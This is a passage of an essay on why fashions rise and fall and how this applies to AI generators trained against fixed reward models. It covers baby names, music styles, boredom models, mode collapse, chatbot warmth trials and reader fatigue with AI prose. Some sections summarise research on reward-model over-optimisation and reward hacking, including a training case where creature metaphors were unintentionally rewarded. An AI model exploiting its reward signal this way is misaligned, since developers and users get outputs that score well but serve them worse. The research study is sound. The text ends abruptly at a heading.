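Names that catch on quickly tend to disappear quickly. National Geographic's *Baby names suggest that cultural trends are abandoned more readily* describes a 2009 study by Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens, who followed more than 2,500 French names and 1,000 American ones over about a century. At their peaks, Charlene, Tricia and Kristi were each given to about one in 500 American girls. Charlene rose slowly until 1950 and declined slowly, while Tricia and Kristi rose faster in the 1950s and 1960s and fell just as sharply. In general, a name that rose 10% faster than another fell 12.5% faster. How quickly a name caught on predicted its decline better than anything else Berger and Le Mens measured, including how popular it had been.

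Berger and Le Mens asked 661 expecting parents about 30 names. The parents were less willing to use the names whose popularity had recently risen fastest, mostly because they saw them as fads. Once the researchers controlled for that perception, the speed of the rise made no difference. When parents avoid a name because they expect its popularity to fade, they help cause it to fade.

The name records alone don't establish this explanation. Bentley and Ormerod (2009), in *Traditional models already explain adoption/abandonment pattern*, objected that the data already fit ordinary models of how trends spread, in which a trend slows because it runs out of new people to adopt it. Berger and Le Mens (2009), in *Reply to Bentley and Ormerod*, disputed a key assumption of these models. Kessler and colleagues' simulation also produced matching rises and falls using only delay and memory, with simulated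 parents who ignored how fast a name had spread. The survey is better evidence that people worry about fads, though what parents say about a list of names may differ from what they choose for their own child.

*Stochasticity in cultural evolution* notes that random copying gives no reason for names to rise and fall at matching speeds, so it is a less likely cause. Clothing brands show the same pattern as names. *Preventing Cultural Tastes from Losing Popularity* (Rackowitz, Veseli and Clement, 2023) found that brands that gain popularity faster also lose it faster.

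### Who starts the next style

Simmel mostly described fashions that start at the top of society. But punk rock and ripped jeans started elsewhere, and rich people still wear diamond rings even though many other people do. In *Fashion and art cycles are driven by counter-dominance signals of elite competition*, Klimek, Kreuzbauer and Thurner (2019) tested three explanations against data on almost eight million albums from Discogs, a crowdsourced music database.

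| Explanation | Who starts the new style | Relation to the leading style |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signalling | The elite, to escape imitators | Strong contrast |
| Random pattern | Anyone | None in particular |
| Counter-dominance | Outsiders who challenge the elite | Strong contrast |

Costly signalling is close to Simmel's view. In the counter-dominance account, which Klimek and colleagues favour, elites enjoy being copied because it shows their influence. They lose their position when outsiders attract followers with an opposing style, much as postmodern architects used showy ornament to protest against the modernist rule that form should follow function. Simmel similarly wrote that women on the margins of respectable society often pioneered fashions. He thought they favoured whatever most opposed the existing style because they resented established institutions.

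The researchers first simulated musicians who copied existing albums at random and sometimes invented a style. Several styles coexisted or one took over for good, but styles did not keep replacing one another. Early leaders kept their advantage because old albums stayed available to copy. Adding any one of the three explanations made a series of styles rise and fall. Klimek and colleagues call this a cycle, but they don't mean that old styles return. Since all three explanations could produce the pattern, the researchers needed other tests.

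The researchers described each of 422 musical styles by the instruments on its albums, giving more weight to unusual instruments, and measured how similar the styles were. They then compared the ten most popular styles with less popular ones, including ten "newcomers" whose share of releases would grow fastest over the next five years. Less popular styles tended to become more like the leading ones (p < 0.001), which suggests imitation.

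If costly signalling drives fashion, with elites moving to new styles to escape their imitators, newcomers should resemble the leading styles of five years later more than the current ones. Klimek and colleagues found no sign of this in music overall (p = 0.68), although they did in folk music (p = 0.01). The overall result doesn't support costly signalling, but it doesn't rule it out either. The evidence against random change was stronger. Newcomers differed from the leading styles much more than randomly chosen less popular styles did (p < 10⁻⁸), as the counter-dominance account predicts.

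The contrast could have other causes. Listeners who were tired of guitars would also welcome a style without them, so habituation would produce much the same result. Klimek and colleagues measured popularity by the number of albums released and had no direct evidence that musicians were challenging anyone. Their method may also exaggerate the contrast. They counted an instrument as part of a style if even one album used it, so styles with few albums tend to have short lists of instruments. Measuring growth in percentages tends to pick out small styles as the fastest-growing, and their short lists may overlap less with those of the leading styles.

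### Resting a favourite

Boredom could also make a society rotate among its styles, without any rivalry between groups. In the model that Das Sarma, Gollapudi and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding Fashion Cycles as a Social Choice*, propose, an item's current value is

value = v − α · M

where v is its value when fresh and α is how boring it can become. M, the memory of past use, lies between 0 and 1. At each step, M shrinks by a fraction r, and using the item adds r back. Value therefore falls with use and recovers with rest.

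Their example is a choice between water and soda. Water is always worth 1. Soda is worth 10 when fresh, but α is also 10, so someone who drank nothing else would eventually get no pleasure from it. Suppose a person always picks whichever drink is better at that moment. They drink soda until its value falls to 1, and then have another soda whenever its value rises slightly above 1. In the long run they average barely more than 1. If they alternate drinks instead, and memory changes slowly, M stays near 0.5. Soda is then worth about 5, and the average is (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

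The best policy is therefore to take a break from the soda while it is still the better drink. Das Sarma and colleagues proved that finding the best schedule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do this efficiently in every large case. But they also proved that a simple rule comes close when memory changes slowly. At each step, the person picks the item with the highest v − 2αM, which counts boredom twice. In this example, the person drinks soda about 45% of the time.

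An extension of the model describes a society that adopts one style at a time. If people influence each other much faster than they get bored, the society behaves approximately like a single person, with influential members counting for more. When people only influence each other positively, boredom causes all the rotation between styles, and without it the society settles on one style permanently.

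To estimate realistic values, Das Sarma and colleagues used Google searches for ten songs and five films. In a simulation with the songs, always choosing the one with the highest v gave an average value of 5.62. Choosing the best song at each moment gave 11.94, and counting boredom twice when choosing gave 13.53. The simulation didn't test how real listeners would respond. The search data covered only the decline after each peak and stopped when an outside event, such as an award, revived interest, so they provide no evidence that appeal recovers with rest, which the rotation depends on. Searches may also fall because people have already found the song.

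### What past data can predict

How well anyone can forecast a fashion depends on what drives it. In the skirt example, two consecutive figures determine all the later ones. If short skirts go from 50% to 20%, the next three figures will be 20%, 50% and 80%. Real fashions are less regular, but a cycle that has repeated several times can still help a forecaster.

Random copying makes fashions much less predictable. Suppose 1% of 10,000 babies receive a certain name, and each later group of 10,000 copies names at random from the group before. The best forecast for any later group is 1%, and knowing whether the name has been rising or falling doesn't improve it. The typical error is about 0.1 percentage points for the next group and about 0.5 points after 25 groups. Under Lappo and Rosenberg's estimates, even the most common papal name, with 21 uses, had only about a 7% chance of being chosen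 in 2025, and there was a 13% chance of a name no pope had used.

A new style is harder still to predict, because past data contain no record of it. Measurements of skirts might help someone predict that skirts would get shorter, but not that women would start wearing leggings. If Klimek and colleagues are right, the next musical style will probably contrast with the current one, but many possible styles would.

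Most novelties fail. In *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, Denrell and Kovács (2015) followed 662,868 words that first appeared in their New York Times archive from 1990 onwards. Only about 3% reached ten mentions in a year. They showed that researchers who study only words that became popular will overestimate how much a recent rise helps a word to keep rising.

Styles that already exist are easier to forecast. *Fashion Forward* (2017) presents a system that identifies visual styles in clothing and tracks their popularity, distinguishing classic styles from those that are rising, declining or re-emerging. A reward model that takes the date as an input could also learn to follow a cycle, but for a 20-year cycle its developers would need labels from several decades. In labels collected over two years, the rising part of a cycle would look just like a lasting change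 in taste.

A good forecast could also change the fashion it predicts. The skirt cycle continues only because designers rely on information that is three years old. If a forecasting service gave them an accurate estimate of the current share, it would remove the delay, and the share would settle at 50%.

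## What happens when a fixed reward model is optimised

A generator can change a fashion more directly than a forecast can, because it can produce large amounts of whatever its reward model favours, while a forecast has an effect only if designers act on it. If people tire of the style as a result, developers could mistake this for over-optimisation, or for preference drift with an outside cause, such as a new generation of readers.

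| Problem | Needs optimisation? | Needs taste to change? | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Yes | No | Newcomers dislike the high-scoring outputs as soon as training ends |
| Outside preference drift | No | Yes | Old labels mispredict choices between works unlike anything the generator makes |
| Induced wear | Yes | Yes | Heavy users go off the favoured style while newcomers still like it |

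To check for induced wear, developers could randomly give some users more variety than others for a few months. Comparing heavy users with light ones would be less reliable, because people who tire of a style may stop using the product, leaving only the heavy users who still like it. True newcomers may also be hard to find, since someone who has never used a generator may have read a lot of its output on other people's websites.

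### When taste stands still

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges because asking people to judge the output at every stage would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, optimised a generator against those smaller models, and checked the output with the large one. The large model never changed, so drifting taste could not have affected the results.

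In one method, the generator writes n answers and the small reward model picks the best. Gao and colleagues found that

true gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, picking the best of about 150 answers gives the largest gain, 1.0. Picking the best of 22,000 gives a gain of only 0.75, even though the chosen answers score higher. These values of α and β are invented, but the formula itself did well in a real test. The researchers chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted results for n up to 60,000.

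Errors in the scores explain part of this. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so picking the highest score selects for both. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, quality rises half as much as the score. Quality would never fall under those assumptions, so the decline must have another cause. One possible cause is that the score keeps rising as something people like becomes more exaggerated, as in peak shift.

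More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on KL divergence. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Both did much better than √M, at 80.3%. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

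The formula suggests that developers should let the generator move further from its starting point only as log M grows. Collecting new feedback can also slow over-optimisation, but the benefit shrinks with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Neither experiment could detect induced wear, because the large reward model's scores did not fall with repeated exposure to similar outputs.

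### How a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

Induced wear can begin with labels that accurately record a slight preference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that one such preference is typicality bias, a tendency to favour conventional text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset with human ratings for correctness and helpfulness, choosing pairs whose correctness ratings were equal. They measured each answer's typicality by its probability under a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no preference training. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, people rated the more typical one as more helpful about 59% of the time.

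People may prefer typical text because it is easier to process, as fluency theory predicts. But some of the effect may not be a bias, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical. Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on four preference datasets, and the models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52 to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because better answers may simply be more probable, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

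Training can make the effect much larger. If typicality adds w · log π₀(x) to the reward, the ideal solution becomes

π(x) proportional to π₀(x)^(1 + w/λ) · e^(true quality/λ)

Suppose a writer asks for a character's name, and the generator starts out suggesting Elara 60% of the time and Marta 40%. The names are equally good. With w = 0.57, one of the estimates in *Verbalized Sampling*, and the light penalty from earlier (λ = 0.2), Elara's share rises to 83%. With λ = 0.05, it rises to 99%.

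The effect should be much weaker for long texts. Zhang and colleagues estimated w from the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the total for the whole text. In their example of extreme repetition, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee produced one about the coffee getting mugged each time.

Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that a generator with mode collapse, meaning it produces only a few of the many possible outputs, may have learned exactly what its developers trained it to do. When the penalty for departing from the original model is light, the ideal solution itself has little variety, so a better training algorithm would not fix this. Equal scores would not fix it either, because if two outputs score the same, training leaves the ratio between their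 probabilities where it started, however light the penalty.

Some evidence suggests that models lose variety during preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu found a model's answers stayed varied while it learned from example answers and became less varied when it learned from preferences. After the preference training, the model's answers to the same question all meant much the same thing for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions. Some of that agreement may be desirable because the questions are factual.

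The same review describes a different cause. Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories that one model had learned from after its initial training. A developer could fix the reward model and still get this pattern. Loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match.

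### The same style for everyone

A style loses its appeal faster if many people encounter it from many sources. Some studies have found that people who write with AI produce work that is more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to each other. If a reward model scored one story at a time, its scores would reflect the improvement but not the similarity.

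Different companies' models may also push writing in the same direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to models from three companies and compared the revisions, using a program that represents a text's meaning as a set of coordinates. The students' changes were fairly small and went in many directions. The models' changes were larger and all went in much the same direction, towards a region that contained none of the human essays. This happened even when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

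Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay about money and happiness, 55 of them with access to a language model. Those who relied on it heavily were more likely to report that the result was less creative and not in their own voice. Participants with access chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with. Participants also judged only the one essay they had just produced, so the trial doesn't show whether readers tire of such essays.

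Researchers disagree about how similar different models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported strong similarity in their answers to open-ended requests. Its main example was that responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, analysed the responses in several ways and found that they do not form two clusters. They also objected that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, since two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe. A stricter comparison left some similarity unexplained, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not settle whether the hivemind is real. They did find that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied, so users who think to do this can avoid some of the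 repetition.

A small case at OpenAI shows most of the steps in induced wear. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that, while training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. A feedback loop in training also spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI writes that one goblin in an answer "could be harmless, even charming", but that employees became concerned as the mentions became more frequent.

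If newcomers still found a single goblin charming while regular users were sick of them, that would be induced wear. But OpenAI describes complaints, not a measured fall in how much users liked the goblins. The reward was also a mistake from the start, so some users may have disliked the first goblin they saw.

### Two styles

Induced wear can do harm even if the reward model is exactly right about newcomers. Suppose style A has a first-sight appeal of 1.0 and style B has 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, new labellers choose A 52.5% of the time, so the preference is barely noticeable. Each style also loses 0.5 times its share of a reader's recent reading, and for now we assume that the generator supplies everything the reader reads. If p is the share of A, then

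reward model's score = 1.0p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 + 0.1p

true appeal = p(1.0 − 0.5p) + (1 − p)(0.9 − 0.5(1 − p)) = 0.4 + 1.1p − p²

The score always rises with p, so training pushes the generator towards producing only A. True appeal has a slope of 1.1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.55, so it peaks when 55% of the output is A.

| Share of A | Reward model's score | True appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
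| 55% | 0.955 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Switching from the best mix to only A raises the score by 0.045 but lowers true appeal by 0.20. For a reader who has had only A, the appeal of A is now 0.5 and that of B would be 0.9, so they would choose B about 60% of the time. New labellers would still choose A, so if the developers asked only them, the reward model would seem as accurate as before.

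### Why a penalty doesn't fix it

A penalty for moving away from the starting model can limit the damage in this example, but only by luck. If the generator starts with equal amounts of A and B, λ = 0.5 gives the ideal 55% share of A, while λ = 0.2 gives 62% and λ = 0.02 gives 99.3%. But if the generator starts with 80% A, no penalty can bring the share below 80%, because the penalty only pulls the generator towards that starting share. Developers also couldn't choose the right λ without knowing how fast readers tire of each style, which the labels don't show.

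Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Stopping early can prevent over-optimisation, but the reward model can still become outdated as tastes change.

Other forms of penalty have a similar weakness. One reverses the direction of the KL divergence, which penalises abandoning a style completely more heavily. A proof in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which concerns problem-solving strategies, implies that B's share in our example would then be at most λ · 0.5/0.1. With λ = 0.02 this is 10%, compared with 0.7% under the usual penalty and the ideal 45%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which favours a single output. The penalty only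 counteracts this tendency and does not remove its source.

Changing the goal can do more, and GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good but improbable outputs so that the generator produces all the good ones equally often. In the two-style example, this would give an even split and a true appeal of 0.70, almost the best possible, even though the reward model doesn't account for boredom. But the old scores would still determine which outputs count as good. If readers tired of both styles and began to like a third that the reward model scores badly, the generator would keep alternating between A and B.

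### When wear matters less

The size of the loss depends on how fast appeal falls, and the rate of 0.5 is invented. If c is the average rate, the best share of A is 1/2 + 0.1/(4c), capped at 100%. In the table, we keep the rate at 0.5 for regular readers who read nothing else and assume that newcomers' liking has not fallen.

| Situation | Average rate c | Best share of A | Loss from producing only A |
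|---|---|---|---|
| Regular readers who read nothing else | 0.5 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Newcomers do half of all the reading | 0.25 | 60% | 0.08 |
| Generator supplies a fifth of what regular readers read | 0.1 | 75% | 0.01 |
| Newcomers do nine-tenths of the reading | 0.05 | 100% | 0 |

A fixed reward model may work well for a product that people use once, such as a tool for writing wedding speeches. It may work less well if the guests have heard the same speech at other weddings. People are more likely to tire of a program's style if they read its output all day.

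Mixing also helps only if the styles are different enough. If reading A made people equally tired of B, the total loss would be 0.5 whatever the mix, and the generator would gain nothing by mixing in B. The reward model would overstate the appeal of both styles but still rank them correctly.

Personalisation can stop one style from filling everybody's reading, which matters if people dislike a style because everyone else has it. But someone who gets only their favourite style will tire of it just as fast.

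Training can also prevent a system from personalising in the first place. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system trained by reinforcement learning had to ask users questions to find out what each wanted. It asked all eight users, including an instrument maker, a doctor and an artist, the same three questions in the same order.

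The argument changes most if exposure makes people like a style more, as it did for Madison and Schiölde's participants, who mostly heard music in the background. Suppose A and B each gain 0.5 times their share of recent reading instead of losing it. Producing only A would then give a true appeal of 1.5, better than any mix. Optimising the fixed reward model would lead to the right choice, though the model would underestimate how much people liked the result. But if B gained 0.8 times its share, producing only B would give 1.7, and the reward model would still score A higher because its labellers had not read enough of B to grow to like it more.

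## Do people tire of AI styles?

Repeated exposure can make people like a style more or less, so developers need to know which happens with AI output. In July 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon argued that language models' prose is basically fine, and that it irritates readers because they see its mannerisms constantly. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, similarly said that "slop", a dismissive word for mass-produced AI content, refers to what is common rather than what is bad. Critics replied that the prose is poor.

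People had linked slop to quantity before. A definition that the programmer Willison (2024) posted on his blog includes content that may feel worthless "because of how much of that particular content is being created". Its examples include Taylor Swift's many alternate versions of her songs, so by this definition people can make slop without AI.

If roon is right, readers are complaining about a style they have seen too often, and even a much better one would start to grate once every model used it. More variety won't help much, though, if the critics are right that the prose itself is poor.

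Researchers could start by giving unlabeled AI prose to people who have read very little of it and to people who read it all day. If roon is right, only the newcomers should like it, whereas if the critics are right, neither group should. A gap between the groups wouldn't quite prove roon right, since heavy readers may have learned to see faults that newcomers miss. It would help to have the heavy readers avoid AI prose for a month and then test them again. Boredom usually lifts at least partly after a rest, but someone who has decided that a style is empty will probably still think so.

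People may also dislike a text just because they know a machine wrote it. If so, their dislike should disappear when they believe a person wrote it, no matter how often they have seen the style.

### A month with the same chatbot

The best evidence on exposure comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial that varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant.

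Kirk and colleagues controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push it towards a trait, or subtract to push it away. Multiplying the pattern by a larger number makes the push stronger. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, with multipliers from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). In a separate test with 297 people, the model seemed steadily warmer as the multiplier rose, and its answers stayed about as coherent.

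In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. After each conversation, they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. About 89% finished the study.

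In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the 20th session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over 19 sessions. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points over the same period, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging.

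Kirk and colleagues describe the fall in ratings as habituation. The rise looks like the mere exposure effect, but both changes could have another cause. Each person encountered only one version and may have come to judge it against what they had grown used to. That would bring the two sets of ratings closer together even if nobody was bored.

People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this did not change reliably over the month. Fatigue with the study would not easily explain why only the warm versions became less engaging. Conversations about personal and emotional matters, however, began 2.6 points more engaging than political ones but lost that lead, and their helpfulness ratings fell even faster relative to those of political conversations. People may have run out of personal problems that a chatbot could help with. Access to earlier conversations made no detectable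 difference to any of these ratings.

People liked moderately warm versions best, and the warmest ones put them off somewhat, much as Berlyne's curve would suggest. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score 100 chatbots released from 2023 to 2025 for the same behaviour. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 chatbot matched a dose of 0.28. If companies keep making chatbots warmer, they could pass the level that people like most.

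People grew more attached to their chatbots even as the warm versions became less engaging. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness averaged six points higher with the warm versions. It rose in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions, but mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Users of the warm versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet people in every group felt less understood as the weeks passed, and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

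Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and Kirk and colleagues think the two diverged here. A company that judged its chatbot by how often people came back might therefore conclude that it was succeeding even as users enjoyed the conversations less.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers typically use in training, systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Their data support this, but the order of preference did not reverse. A reward model trained on the first conversations would still have ranked the more engaging side higher, as people did four weeks later, but would have made its lead look nearly three times too large. That error matters when developers weigh one quality against another. If extra warmth lowered an equally valued quality by eight points,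 the trade would look worthwhile after one conversation but like a mistake by the 20th.

The trial tested a conversational manner, and people may respond differently to pictures or prose. Participants may also have learned, for example, that the warm chatbots' interest in them was insincere, which would fit the decline in feeling understood. If so, they were finding a fault more than getting bored, and critics of AI prose could cite the result as easily as roon could.

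### Repeated pictures and messages

Experiments with AI pictures have found much less change, but they were much shorter. Smith (2025) used the image generator DALL·E 2 to make 42 surrealist landscapes for a Duke University dissertation, *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*. People saw some of them three times, for three seconds each, and then rated all 42 on a five-point scale. In a study of 303 people, average liking was 3.13 for the repeated pictures and 3.11 for the new ones. An earlier study of 88 people also found no reliable difference.

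Three brief viewings may be too few to bore anyone. The design also could not have detected boredom with the style as a whole. Every picture came from the same generator and most looked similar, so people who were tired of dreamlike landscapes would have given the new ones lower ratings too. Smith might have found signs of this by checking whether ratings fell from the first picture to the last, but had to leave picture order out of the analysis because the statistical model would not work with it.

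Another of Smith's experiments suggests that repetition can make art less moving without making people like it less. In the experiment, 166 people saw half of a set of 20 abstract paintings three times, then rated all 20. Those who rated how much they liked the paintings gave the repeated and new ones almost the same score (2.97 and 2.98). Those who rated how much the paintings moved them gave the repeated ones 2.96 and the new ones 3.19. The lower score is more surprising because Smith had chosen the paintings whose ratings rose most with repetition in an earlier study. A reward model trained on answers to "which do you like?" could miss this drop in how much people are moved. Smith did not ask whether the AI landscapes moved people less when repeated.

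According to *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), the share of people who click on phone notifications written from a fixed template typically falls by 15 to 25% in 30 days. Messages that a language model rewords each time lose clicks more slowly. One such system, PushGen, had 18% more engagement than templates after four weeks. Here AI slows the decline by replacing one repeated sentence with many different ones. But people may also stop clicking because they have learned that the messages are seldom useful.

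Some heavy readers of AI prose report that their reactions have changed. Seager (2026), in *Write it yourself*, is still excited by what the models can do but says reading their prose has become noticeably more irritating. Thane Ruthenis, whom Willison (2025) quotes, at first found the summaries from Deep Research, an AI research tool, dense, intelligent and pleasant to read, but later said "the effect is gone". By then Ruthenis had also decided that most of their content was slop, so this may be another case of someone finding a fault rather than tiring of the style.

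A more telling example comes from a commenter on the LessWrong post *llm style slop is absolutely everywhere*, who now has the same "ugh, this is slop" reaction to professional non-fiction from a decade or more ago. The commenter also now finds once-respectable devices, such as grouping things in threes, unpleasant. That writing has not changed, and no chatbot wrote it. The commenter may have tired of the style after reading so much similar prose, as roon's argument implies, or may dislike it because it now reminds them of AI. People who post about AI prose also read far more of it than most, and those who never tired of it have less reason to write about it.

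### First impressions

Roon's view also requires that people like AI prose before they have had too much of it. Several experiments suggest that many do. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026), 101 readers compared ten short stories from the winning entries of a fiction competition with ten by the language model GPT-4o. To keep the subjects similar, GPT-4o summarised the premise of each human story and then wrote a new one from the summary alone. The readers did not know where the stories came from. They enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of comparisons.

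Klinge and colleagues argue that such AI stories are kitsch, meaning work that uses familiar emotions and a competent, conventional style to please as many people as possible. Each reader first chose a definition of kitsch. Readers who took it to mean emotionally charged writing picked the AI story as kitschier in 85% of their judgements, compared with 32% for readers who took it to mean bad art.

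Some readers defined kitsch as writing that is easy to follow. When they thought the AI story was the kitschier of a pair, they enjoyed it more 80% of the time, compared with 52% when they thought the human story was. This fits fluency theory. Klinge and colleagues warn researchers not to treat enjoyment as a measure of artistic value.

Each person judged only five pairs, so we can infer little about how they would feel after 500. The researchers could check whether the preference for AI stories weakened between the first pair and the fifth, but people would hardly tire of a style after five stories.

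Trained readers can react quite differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models and professionally trained writers produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Some of the AI passages came from models given only instructions and examples, and others came from versions of ChatGPT with extra training on one author's complete works. The judges were 28 readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. They did not know who or what had written each passage.

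The table shows how often each group thought the AI passage was better written. The percentages in the middle column follow from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | AI with instructions and examples | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| With an MFA | 27% | 58% |
| Without an MFA | 57% | 70% |

The MFA readers' low opinion of the ordinary AI passages supports the critics. But people with that training have usually read a lot of fiction, so they may be more tired of clichés than other readers are. They also came from the same pool as the human writers and may have shared the writers' taste, although none of them judged their own passages. The other readers hardly agreed with each other, so their 57% may combine strong preferences in both directions.

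A detection program recognised 97% of the ordinary AI passages but only 3% of those from models given the extra training. Before that training, MFA readers tended to reject the passages the program rated most likely to be AI. Measures of style, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of this tendency, and the rest is unexplained. After the training, style accounted for almost none of the tendency.

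Chakrabarty and colleagues show that trained readers can prefer AI prose when it isn't written in the usual AI style. The new passages were presumably both better written and unlike the AI prose that readers had met before, so either difference could explain the preference. Giving readers hundreds of passages in one of the new styles could help separate the two explanations. If they began to prefer the old AI style, exposure would be the more likely reason. The extra training and writing cost a median of $81 per author, so a company could afford to offer many styles and change them often.

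Figures on the supply of AI work don't measure how much people like it. Klinge and colleagues cite estimates that AI produced 28% of the new music uploaded to the streaming service Deezer in September 2025, and half of the photos on Adobe Stock in April 2025. They also mention a YouTube channel of AI videos, some with 20 million views. But the number of uploads depends on how cheaply people can make them, and people may watch a video out of curiosity. Plays or sales per work, followed over several years, would be a better guide to whether the public was tiring of AI work.

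### Mannerisms and hard sentences

Readers can tire of a model's style only if its texts have something in common, and they do. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that researchers could use characteristic words to identify which model had written a text, with 97% accuracy. According to a catalogue of AI habits that Astral Codex Ten quotes, people can also learn to recognise the style of R1's fiction on sight after about ten samples.

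But readers may misjudge how common a particular habit is. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes research on epanorthosis, a figure from classical rhetoric in which a writer makes a statement and immediately corrects it, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The research found early signs that language models use this figure more than people do in some genres and less in others. Readers who have learned to associate it with AI will probably notice it more often, even in genres where models use it less than people do.

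The critics' best evidence is about how hard AI sentences are to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. These included stacked nouns ("reader-patience budget"), nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and verbs that normally need a living subject but were used without one (an asymmetry that "bites").

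All nine of the most advanced models produced more of these verbs with inanimate subjects, and more rare word sequences, than the human texts contained. Most also placed related words further apart. The human texts were only a rough match, with film subtitles standing in for chat, so Clark and colleagues also translated the AI sentences into Japanese and back. This kept most of the meaning and removed many of the difficult constructions, which suggests the models could have said the same things more plainly. Translation tends to make any writing more ordinary, but it changed the older Llama models' text much less.

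Readers have a reason to dislike a sentence the first time they read it if it takes more work to understand. Repetition might even help them like it, as it can with a difficult piece of music. But Clark and colleagues' comparison counted constructions and did not measure readers' enjoyment. It also used much newer models than the experiments on first impressions, which used GPT-4o and others of its generation. Readers who enjoyed GPT-4o's easy stories might not enjoy the denser prose of 2026.

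Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on mathematics, code and reasoning, which rewards correct answers and favours dense text. To test this, they trained a model with a penalty for length. It learned to choose the shorter of two phrasings, even for kinds of phrasing that had not come up in training. If they are right, this part of the style does not come from a stale reward model, and fresh preference labels would remove it only if they outweighed the pressure to be brief. Developers can make some progress, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult constructions.

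### From marker word to label

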